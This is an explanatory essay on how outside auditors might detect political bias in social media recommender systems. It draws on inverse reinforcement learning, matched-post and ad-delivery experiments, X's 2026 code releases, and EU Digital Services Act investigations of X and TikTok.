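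The auditor still doesn't know w or b, because endless combinations would fit the feeds. But all of them favour Party R, which answers the political question. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that it is often unnecessary to identify an objective uniquely, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same result in a given application.

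### Hidden predictions

The sceptic's strongest point is that, in practice, the auditor doesn't know the predictions. Suppose the auditor matches two posts because 1% of viewers have replied to each, but the platform predicts that this user has a 2.5% chance of replying to Party R's post and a 1% chance of replying to Party D's. Rule A then scores the posts at 0.30 and 0.15. Rule B's bonus produces the same 0.15 gap between truly matched posts, so the auditor can't tell from the gap which rule the platform uses.

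Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a similar problem in people. What someone does depends on their goals and on their planner, the process that turns goals into actions, including any biases and mistakes. They proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. Watching the person in more situations does not solve this. Preferring simple explanations does not solve it either, because for every sensible account of someone's goals, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

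A recommender's predictions play a role similar to that of the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's model. A system designed to increase replies, with accurate predictions, would rank posts in the same order as a system designed to reduce replies, with its predictions reversed. We would dismiss the second possibility only because we assume that companies train their models to predict accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers always need some assumption of this kind and cannot get it from behaviour alone.

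The assumption that predictions are accurate is much easier to defend for a recommender than for a person. Engineers have published how they train these models, and the training loss penalises wrong predictions. An auditor can therefore reasonably assume that, averaged over many users, the predictions are close to what people do.

Under Rule B, if two posts each have a 5% chance of a like, a Party R post with a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.25, the same as a Party D post with a 4% chance. Party R posts would therefore reach the same place in the feed with fewer replies. An auditor with records of many real users' reactions could test for this shortfall, but the feed alone doesn't contain those records. The shortfall also wouldn't prove steering, because a real formula counts a dozen or more actions. Party R posts might have ranked as high because users viewed them for longer, which outsiders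 can measure only roughly.

The candidate pool is a smaller obstacle on services where people follow accounts. A test account on X can follow both authors, so both posts will probably at least enter the pool. On TikTok, where most videos come from strangers, following both authors would help much less.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inferring a recommender's objective from its feeds is an instance of inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal control system could recover the costs it was minimising. In 1998 Stuart Russell noted that the problem has no unique solution.

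In 2000, Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that fit a given behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and identified degenerate solutions as a key difficulty. The simplest gives an agent the same reward whatever it does. Every action is then equally good, so this reward function fits any behaviour. The equivalent for a feed is a formula in which every weight is zero and the system happens to break ties in the order observed.

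Cao and colleagues calculated how much information is missing in one version of the problem, where the agent chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. If there are 100 situations and 10 possible actions in each, the observer wants to know 1,000 rewards. The agent's action probabilities supply only 900 independent numbers, because the 10 probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so 100 numbers remain undetermined.

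An observer who sees only an agent's actions cannot tell whether it took an action for the immediate reward or for what the action would lead to. A recommender system might likewise show someone a political video because she will watch it now or because it will bring her back tomorrow. Feeds therefore reveal even less about a company's business measures, such as return visits, than about its scoring rule.

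Experiments can supply some of the missing information. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates differences between reward functions that affect behaviour from those that only change the units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Likewise, doubling every weight and bonus in a scoring formula leaves the feed unchanged. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this kind of ambiguity "merely representational and of no real consequence".

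Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely design an agent's environments can recover everything else about its rewards in surprisingly few experiments. Cao and colleagues similarly found that an agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. Auditors can apply the same idea on a small scale by using matched posts to give the system a choice where the two rules would produce different results.

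These proofs are only a partial answer to the sceptic, because they assume that the observer knows how the environment works and that the agent pursues its reward either perfectly or with a known kind of randomness. An auditor of TikTok knows much less. If the predictions are hidden and could be wrong in any way, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and more experiments will not help. An auditor who can control the predictions, or at least assume that they are accurate, is in a much better position.

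### Recovering appeal from clicks

Engineers face a similar problem when they use clicks to learn which results people want. People can click only on what they notice, and they notice the top of a list more than the bottom. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, write the chance of a click as:

c(x, t) = r(x) × o(t)

Here r(x) is the chance that item x is relevant to the user, and o(t) is the chance that the user notices an item shown under conditions t, such as its position on the page. Suppose 20% of users click the item in first place and 10% click a different item in second place. The second item may be half as relevant, or it may be equally relevant but half as likely to be noticed. If the engineers swap the items and the first item's click rate falls to 10%, they know that position caused the difference.

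The researchers proved exactly when relevance can be recovered, apart from its overall scale. The test uses a graph in which each display condition is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the same kind of item has appeared under both. The data can separate relevance from visibility if and only if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, however many clicks the engineers collect. Swapping a few well-chosen items between display conditions can supply the missing lines.

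*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) found that exact swaps are not always necessary in a related type of model, because sufficiently similar items can also connect the positions. But it also found that if the model of user behaviour is slightly wrong, and its errors are related to where the existing system places items, that placement can make the errors worse.

Both results matter to an auditor who uses public likes as a stand-in for appeal, as the engagement models in the 2024 TikTok audit did. A video's likes depend on how appealing it is, how many people TikTok showed it to, and which people those were. If Republican videos go almost entirely to one audience and Democratic videos to another, the auditor cannot tell whether one party's videos are more appealing or its audience likes more of what it sees. More data of the same kind would not help, but showing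 some of the same videos to both audiences would.

### Matched posts in advertising

Researchers have come closest to running a matched-post test in advertising, because advertisers write the posts, choose the audience and get reports on who saw each post. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) describes an experiment on Facebook with advertisements for Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and voting in general.

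Facebook reported the location of the people it reached but not their political party. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences with Democrats from one half of the state and Republicans from the other, then repeated this with the halves reversed. They ran all three advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and audiences. Democrats made up almost 70% of the people who saw the Sanders advertisement, 47% of those who saw the neutral one and less than 40% of those who saw the Trump one.

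Users might have caused this difference by reacting differently to the candidates. To rule this out, the researchers made three identical-looking advertisements, each with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked went to the same government information page. But when Facebook's software checked the links, the researchers' server sent it a Trump campaign page, a Sanders campaign page or a neutral page, depending on the advertisement.

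Facebook delivered the advertisements along party lines even though all users saw the same thing, so users' reactions cannot explain the difference. In one conservative audience, the advertisement that seemed to link to Sanders cost 1.5 times as much as the one that seemed to link to Trump to reach the same number of people. In the corresponding liberal audience, the Trump version cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders version.

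The experiment controlled what users saw but not what Facebook predicted. Facebook told advertisers that it favoured relevant advertisements and judged relevance partly by its estimate of how likely a person was to respond. Its model may have predicted that conservatives would ignore a link to Sanders. A rule that matched advertisements to users' politics could have produced the same figures. In either case, the system put each candidate at a disadvantage with the other side's voters, which is different from favouring one party overall.

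A longer test might separate the two explanations. Since users saw identical advertisements, a model that kept learning from their reactions should gradually stop predicting a difference, and the skew should shrink. If the skew came from a fixed rule about party, it would not shrink. These advertisements ran for only two days, which was probably too short to tell.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why men and women saw different job ads. They advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces differed in gender balance, such as delivery driving for the pizza chain Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where most were women. Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by gender in a way that qualifications could not justify,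 but they found no such skew on LinkedIn.

The comparison rules out one explanation, but the researchers say the remaining skew could come from optimising for engagement or training on biased data. The remaining skew therefore does not show that Facebook had a rule about gender. A political audit that matched posts by length, topic and number of followers would have the same limitation.

### Why ordinary posts are hard to match

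Changing only the party's name in a post that accuses a politician of lying also changes the post's predicted engagement, so the two versions are not a match. A Party D supporter will probably react differently to each version, and a good model will predict that difference.

If the auditor made one version milder until the predictions were equal, the two posts would differ in tone as well as party, and a filter against insults could explain any remaining gap. Showing each version to the opposite party's supporters doesn't solve the problem either, because one party's supporters may reply to attacks more than the other's.

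Matching posts by today's predictions would also miss the lasting effects of a deleted rule. If a platform had held back Party D's posts for a year, its model's predictions for them might still be too low, even though the current formula had no political term.

The best approach is probably to test many varied pairs of posts, using new accounts that give the platform little history for its predictions. If Party R's posts came first for supporters of both parties, whether the posts were jokes, policy announcements or attacks, an explanation based on predictions would need a separate coincidence for each kind of post. This would be strong evidence of a political term in the objective, but not proof.

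### What a causal framework adds

Many arguments about audits come from mixing up different questions. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask auditors to specify what they change, what outcome they observe, and how they quantify it. The researchers also separate three levels of question.

An associational question asks what goes with what, such as what share of conservatives' feeds is conservative. An interventional question asks what would happen if someone changed something, and uses the notation:

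P(A | do(H = h))

Here A is what the system recommends and H is the user's history. The expression gives the probability of each recommendation when an auditor sets the history to h, instead of finding people who already have that history. The TikTok audit estimated something like this by assigning partisan videos to otherwise similar accounts. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened to a particular user in the past. For example, would a woman whose feed is now full of cat videos have had a more varied one if she had reacted to them differently? Sharma and colleagues say the quantities needed to answer such questions are hard, if not impossible, to obtain in practice.

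The framework shows which experiment is missing, though it doesn't make a hidden objective identifiable. A direct test of Rule B would set the bonus b to zero and leave the users, predictions and candidate pool unchanged, which would give P(A | do(b = 0)). Only the platform can set b to zero. Outsiders can change what an account watches, and X's users can switch to a chronological feed, but neither action does the same thing.

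Sharma and colleagues tested their methods on about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, not on a live platform. They compared an auditor who could inspect the system's mathematics with one who could only change ratings and observe the resulting recommendations. The second auditor measured one user's influence over another's recommendations equally well, but found less of the influence that users had over their own recommendations. Even this auditor could query the system freely, which auditors of TikTok cannot do.

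### Choosing between candidate objectives

Choosing from a short list of possible objectives is easier than discovering an unknown one. In *Why am I seeing this?*, Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025) tried the easier task without seeing any recommendations. They used academic co-authorship records as a stand-in for a social network and simulated how people would behave under several recommenders, including one that promoted the most popular papers and another that promoted popular papers on an author's usual topics.

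For each simulated dataset, the researchers trained a separate model of user behaviour for each recommender, assuming that recommender had been in use. The correct assumption usually gave the best fit. The exception was an artificial recommender that used information from the future, which no real platform could have.

This result is encouraging, but the true recommender was always among the candidates being compared. Suppose a platform used Rule B, which has a political term, and an auditor compared only Rule A, which has none, with a chronological feed. Rule A might fit best, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that there was no political term. The simulated users also came from the researchers' own model, and real people are less predictable.

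Simulation can also show what an objective without a political term can produce. *Auditing the audits* describes an imitation of Twitter that ranked tweets only by the sum of their predicted chances of being liked and retweeted. The researchers trained the predictions on volunteers' behaviour and simulated feeds for 6,363 French accounts over 15 days in March 2023. Across all users, the ranking showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 69.6% more often than a chronological feed did, and the right gained more than the left.

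The researchers divided users by political leaning and found that the ranking mostly promoted politicians from each user's own side. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from the governing centrists, but they also saw more from some far-right members, up to about twice as many. The researchers attribute this to a shared hostility to elites, which a simple left–right scale does not measure.

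An auditor who found the same overall pattern on a live platform might suspect a rule favouring the right, but the simulation had no such rule. The simulation does not show that the real Twitter had none, because it left out posts from accounts people didn't follow, and its amplification figures differed from those Twitter's own researchers had reported.

Outsiders can also form a hypothesis about a single weight. Epstein and colleagues did this for replies on X, but it took Bier, who had worked inside the company, to confirm it.

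### Do test accounts get an ordinary user's feed?

All these tests are less useful if the platform treats test accounts differently. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warn in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that some recommenders might be able to detect sock puppets and respond to them differently. TikTok has banned test accounts during several audits, so it does detect some of them. There seems to be no public evidence that it shows suspected test accounts politically different feeds, but a company that wanted to hide a political rule would have a reason to do so.

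A platform could also treat test accounts differently without trying to deceive anyone. It might show a suspected bot safer and more popular videos until it decides whether to ban the account. If a political rule applied only to accounts more than a month old, auditors using week-old test accounts would miss it.

Ordinary design choices can also distort an audit's results. In the simulated Twitter, the researchers varied how many accounts each user followed. For users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With a realistic number of follows, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An auditor whose test accounts followed few others would have concluded that ranking made the median tweet less than twice as old, when it was nearly six times as old for users with a realistic number of follows.

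How far an account scrolls also affects the measurement. An auditor who recorded only the first 10 tweets would have found that ranking reduced the variety of authors by 40%, compared with 30% for sessions of realistic length. An auditor could easily make a similar error when measuring political skew, although neither of these errors involves politics.

The best check is to compare the test accounts' feeds with feeds donated by real people. If the feeds of donors who had watched similar videos showed the same skew, special treatment of test accounts would be an unlikely explanation. If only the test accounts' feeds were skewed, the auditor would have learned something about how the platform treats new or suspicious accounts, but little about what voters see.

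### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

The easiest claim to support is that a skew exists. An auditor needs enough accounts, a suitable baseline and unbiased labels for the posts, but does not need to know the system's ranking scores. Critics can still dispute whether the accounts resemble real users.

Showing that a particular explanation fails is harder, because the explanation has to be specific enough to predict what the feeds would contain. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, tested whether public popularity could account for the skew on TikTok. A failed prediction counts against the version tested, but not against every related one, such as an explanation based on private viewing time. Ruling out several explanations that don't involve political steering also does not establish that steering occurred, because the list may be incomplete.

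To show that the objective contains a political term, an auditor has to separate the effect of party from the effect of predicted engagement. Neither the TikTok audit nor the main experiment on X did this. Well-designed matched posts could provide good evidence, especially if the same party gained across many kinds of post and user. Even then, the cause might be a general rule that happens to affect one party, such as a penalty for links to websites that its supporters often share.

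Feeds provide the least evidence about intention. A suspiciously timed change, such as one around Musk's endorsement of Trump, may only reflect the news. Even knowing the exact formula would not be enough to establish intention, since an executive might have chosen Rule A's heavy weight on replies to help Party R win.

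## What published code and inside access add

No single company record is enough to answer every question about a feed. For example, an executive's reasons for weighting replies heavily might be in an email, but they will not be in the code.

| Disclosure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The steps and rules, including any that mention a party or a person | Whether the live system runs this code, and what its models have learned |
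| Weights | How much each predicted action counts | The predictions that the weights multiply |
| Trained model | What the system predicts for a given user and post | Why it learned to predict that |
| Training data | Whose behaviour the model learned from, and when | What the rest of the system does with the predictions |
| Logged candidates and scores | The stage at which a party gained or lost posts | Why that stage favoured the party |
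| Records of experiments and changes | What a change did to exposure, if the company measured it, and who approved it | Often, the reason for approving it |
| Staff communications | What people knew and wanted | Whether the change had the effect they wanted |

Published code can show that a platform boosts certain posts, but not how much the boost changes their reach. The code that Twitter published in March 2023 raised the scores of posts by paying subscribers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, only the company's own experiments could show how many more people saw those posts because of the boost. Suppose a boost doubles a post's score from 0.10 to 0.20. The boost changes nothing if posts need a score of 0.25 to be shown, but if they need 0.15, it takes the post from no readers to possibly thousands.

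### A tilt that no line of code states

X uses lists of numbers to match users with posts from accounts they don't follow. Training software, rather than engineers, sets these numbers by adjusting them until they predict people's reactions well, and posts that appeal to the same people end up with similar numbers. Since people's likes often divide along party lines, one of the numbers may come to track party affiliation even though nobody has labelled any post as political.

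In an invented example, this number is +1 for Party X's supporters and posts and −1 for Party Y's. The system multiplies the user's number by the post's, so posts from a user's own side score 1 and posts from the other side score −1. That treats the parties equally. But the system has no data on a new user, so it uses the average of all existing users' numbers. If 60% of them support Party X and 40% support Party Y, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. For every new user, a Party X post scores 0.2 and a Party Y post scores −0.2.

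The code would contain an instruction to multiply two lists and another to give new users the average. The 0.2 would be in the trained model, and the reason for it would be in the training data.

Something like this might explain a result from the 2024 US election. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran 120 test accounts on X for six weeks, and the neutral accounts, which followed nobody, saw disproportionately right-leaning posts, according to Democracy Reporting International. A rule favouring the right could also have produced these feeds. Access to the trained model and its training data would help auditors distinguish between the two explanations.

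### Finding the stage where a tilt enters

A log of every post the system considered, with the predictions and scores it gave each one, would be more useful for most audits than the code. An auditor could use such a log to count each party's posts at each stage.

| Stage | Party X posts | Party Y posts | Party X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible posts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Candidate pool | 330 | 270 | 55% |
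| Top 100 by weighted sum | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| Top 40 after late adjustments | 28 | 12 | 70% |

The late adjustments introduce most of the political tilt, so the auditor can examine them instead of predicted engagement. The cause may still be something other than political steering, such as a limit on repeated posts from the same author.

Logged predictions would also expose the hidden 0.15 bonus for Party R in the earlier example. If a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and the weights are 1 and 5, its score should be 0.10. A logged score of 0.25 would show that something had added 0.15. If every Party R post had the same addition and no other post did, it would be hard to explain as anything but a rule about party.

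When several parts of a recommender overlap, it can be harder to find out why an item was left out. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender in which nine methods each nominate up to 200 films. The nominations are merged into a pool of 200, from which a ranking model chooses ten to display. For one user, *Mary Poppins* came 15th and missed the list. Switching off one method, which had not nominated the film, made no difference. Switching off three other methods instead also left the film off the list. With all four off, it came sixth, because the first method had been supporting its competitors.

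The researchers examined 258,809 cases in which a film or product did or did not appear. They counted a component as responsible if switching it off changed the result, either alone or after other changes that had left the result the same. Tests that switched off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the responsible components. A company could therefore truthfully report that switching off each suspected component in turn had not changed the parties' exposure, even if several components together were causing a tilt.

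Li and colleagues reran the later stages for every combination of settings. Nine methods that can each be on or off give 512 combinations. A large platform has far more components, and the researchers do not claim that an exhaustive search would work there. Their method is also not a way to infer anyone's intent.

### What X published in 2026

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish within a week all the code X uses to recommend posts and advertisements, with updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). X released code on 20 January. The release described a system built around a transformer that X had adapted from Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind chatbots.

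X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a fact about a post that engineers choose to give the model, such as whether the post contains a picture. The 2023 system used hundreds of such features, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

Some hand-written rules remain after the removal of these inputs. People still choose the weights, and the code still lowers the ranking of posts from repeated authors and from outside the user's network. X's code from August 2026 also contains a boost for little-known authors. According to Antipov, it can lift a post to around 15th or 16th place if the post is less than a day old, has had fewer than about 1,000 views and comes from an account with no more than 1,000 followers. The rule is not political, but it shows that X can still move a chosen kind of post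 to a specific position.

Where X replaced hand-written parts with a neural network, the code became less informative to read. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that decisions are moving into networks that even X's engineers may not understand. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), he called the January release "redacted" and said that nobody could use it for auditing. X withheld the weights, citing security, and also withheld the trained model and the training data. The release also lacked the promised advertising code. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, made similar criticisms of the 2023 release.

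The next substantial release came on 15 May, more than sixteen weeks later. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, counted 187 changed files and over 18,000 new lines. X added code for placing advertisements and classifying posts, and a small trained model that let outsiders run the whole process. It still withheld the live model's weights. The small model is useful for learning how the parts fit together, but its predictions may differ from those of the much larger live one, so a tilt in one would be poor evidence of a tilt in the other.

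The model predicts reactions to each post independently of the other candidates. An auditor with access to the live model could therefore change one detail of a post, such as its author, and measure the effect on the predictions without reconstructing the rest of the feed.

In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to have outsiders check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

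The release of 13 August went much further than the previous ones. Besides the weights, X published the filters that limit a post's visibility and the code for training the model. Many users misread some of the weights. A report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, so they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained the next day that each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of that action, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

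The filters matter more for political steering. They depend on labels that X attaches to posts and accounts, and a label for breaking the civic integrity rules can confine a post to its author's own page. Auditors can now see in the code what this label does, but not whether X applies it equally to both parties. X is also testing a tool that lets users download a record of labels that may have limited their reach. Politicians from each party could share these files with researchers, but Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) points out that the files contain mainly aggregate statistics. The trial also covers only a random group of eligible accounts.

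Even after August, outsiders cannot reproduce a real user's feed. X supplied synthetic data for experiments instead of its users' records, and some settings differ between groups of users in X's own tests. According to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, X showed the code to some academics before publishing it, but Musk had promised a check of the live system. The published version may also go out of date quickly. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, reported on 20 October that Musk had announced two more changes to the recommender.

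X's best defence is that its rivals publish much less. "No other social media companies do this," Musk wrote in January, and heise online agreed that X had disclosed more than other networks, though not enough to check whether it favoured certain political content. The August release strengthens Musk's argument because, if the published code is the code X runs, an auditor can search it for a bonus given to one party. No outsider can do the same with the full ranking code of TikTok or Instagram.

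### Heated videos and Elon Musk's posts

Two of the best-known deliberate boosts became public through employees. In January 2023, Forbes reported that staff at TikTok and ByteDance could select a video and push it into For You feeds until it reached a chosen number of views, a practice they called "heating". The report relied on internal documents and six current and former employees. Staff used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some had used it on their own or their partners' accounts.

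According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to introduce celebrities and new creators, and that these were about 0.002% of the videos in American feeds. Both figures could be right, since a tiny share of videos can collect a much larger share of views.

TikTok did not label heated videos, so an auditor would have seen only that they were popular. Heating could also distort the results of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues used to test whether popularity explained the political skew on TikTok. If staff had heated a party's videos, the extra plays and likes would have been counted as ordinary popularity.

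In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got far more views than his own. According to Platformer, about 80 people worked on the problem, and engineers then let Musk's posts bypass Twitter's filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000. Musk denied that Twitter had boosted his posts above normal levels and said that his likes and views relative to his followers proved it.

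Feeds recorded that week could have shown a surge in Musk's posts, but not the multiplier, the exemption from the filters or the reason for either. The reason affects how we classify the boost. The boost was deliberate, but if Platformer's sources were right, Musk wanted a bigger audience than Biden, and any advantage to the right may have been a by-product. Leaks like these depend on which employees talk and what they know, so the absence of a leak is weak evidence that a company has not intervened.

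When Twitter published its code at the end of March 2023, readers found labels that marked posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes affected each group, and the company soon removed them from the public code. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, many Republicans had believed that Twitter was restricting their reach under Jack Dorsey, so the company had a good reason to take such measurements.

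If the engineers' explanation was accurate, Twitter had records of how its changes affected each party, which an auditor would want most. Removing the labels may have made the code look more neutral, but if Twitter also stopped taking the measurements, its engineers became less likely to notice when a change favoured one party.

### What EU law can compel

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the public, auditors, researchers and regulators different levels of access. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain why some count more than others, but they can do this without publishing numerical weights. Under Article 17, a platform that demotes a post as a moderation measure must explain this to the user who posted it. Democracy Reporting International argues that secretly suppressing certain politicians could therefore break the law.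 This duty would not normally apply when a post just gets a low score from the ranking model.

Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to elections and public debate, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The first published assessments contained very little about recommenders, according to Democracy Reporting International. Article 37 requires the platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors get access to internal data and premises to check whether the company has complied with the Act. Because the Act does not explicitly require political balance, a platform could pass the audit with a feed that clearly favours one party.

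Article 40 is the most useful provision for questions that can't be answered from feeds alone. It lets regulators demand data and require a platform to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it. Approved researchers have a right to non-public data and could request, for example, each party's weekly share of the candidate pool and of the posts users saw. Comparing the two would show whether a tilt entered before or after scoring. Democracy Reporting International says researchers still face substantial barriers to getting data in practice.

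The European Commission has stronger powers. It can inspect a company's premises, order access to its algorithms, and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The investigations of X and TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025, it asked for internal documents about X's recommender and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes until the end of that year. The request was well chosen because records of changes can show who altered a system and why, even after the company has replaced the code.

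In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for transparency failures involving its paid blue checkmarks, its register of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. The fine did not address whether X's feed favours a party. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of the recommender to include the move to a system based on Grok.

The Commission opened its election case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election was annulled. The case concerns whether TikTok did enough to limit risks from its recommender, including manipulation by coordinated accounts. A platform could fail to do enough even if nobody at the company wanted a particular candidate to win. In November 2026, the EU called for changes to the For You page over users' mental health, which do not settle the election case.

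In January 2025, the French member of parliament Éric Bothorel complained to the Paris prosecutor about bias in X's algorithm. The prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an inquiry into suspected offences that included distorting the operation of an automated data-processing system. In July 2025, X denied the allegations, called the inquiry politically motivated, and said it had refused to give the authorities its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts.

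In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April. By then the inquiry also covered material produced by Grok. French criminal law generally requires intent for offences of this kind, so a skewed feed alone would not be enough to convict anyone. Staff messages and records of changes could matter far more to prosecutors than the code X published that August.

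### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Companies' argument that weights are trade secrets has weakened since X published its own. Any rival can now read how much weight X gives a reply or a copied link. After only a few months, it is too early to judge the commercial damage, but a competitor would probably gain more from the trained model and the years of user records behind it. Companies therefore have a better case for withholding the model and records from the public than for withholding the weights.

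The law lets a platform ask a regulator to amend a researcher's data request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the platform must propose another way to provide the data. An auditor who wants to know where a political tilt enters may need only the counts for each stage of the recommender, which would reveal little to a competitor.

Privacy is a much stronger objection to publishing training data and full logs than to publishing weights. A person's viewing history can reveal their politics, religion or health, whereas weights contain nothing about any individual. Approved researchers could work with detailed records on the company's own servers and take away only totals for large groups.

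Publishing a recommender's ranking rules can make gaming worse. X gives a copied link 40 times the weight of a like, so marketers have a reason to ask readers to copy links. But design can limit some abuses even when everyone knows the rules. Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post appeared in the user's home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have little effect. Spam thresholds are harder to protect through design, but a company could show them to an auditor without publishing them.

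Cryptography might eventually reduce the need to choose between secrecy and inspection. Li and colleagues cite systems that can prove a company has run an agreed audit on a particular model and dataset without revealing either. An auditor would still need to confirm that this model was the one producing people's feeds and that the data was complete.
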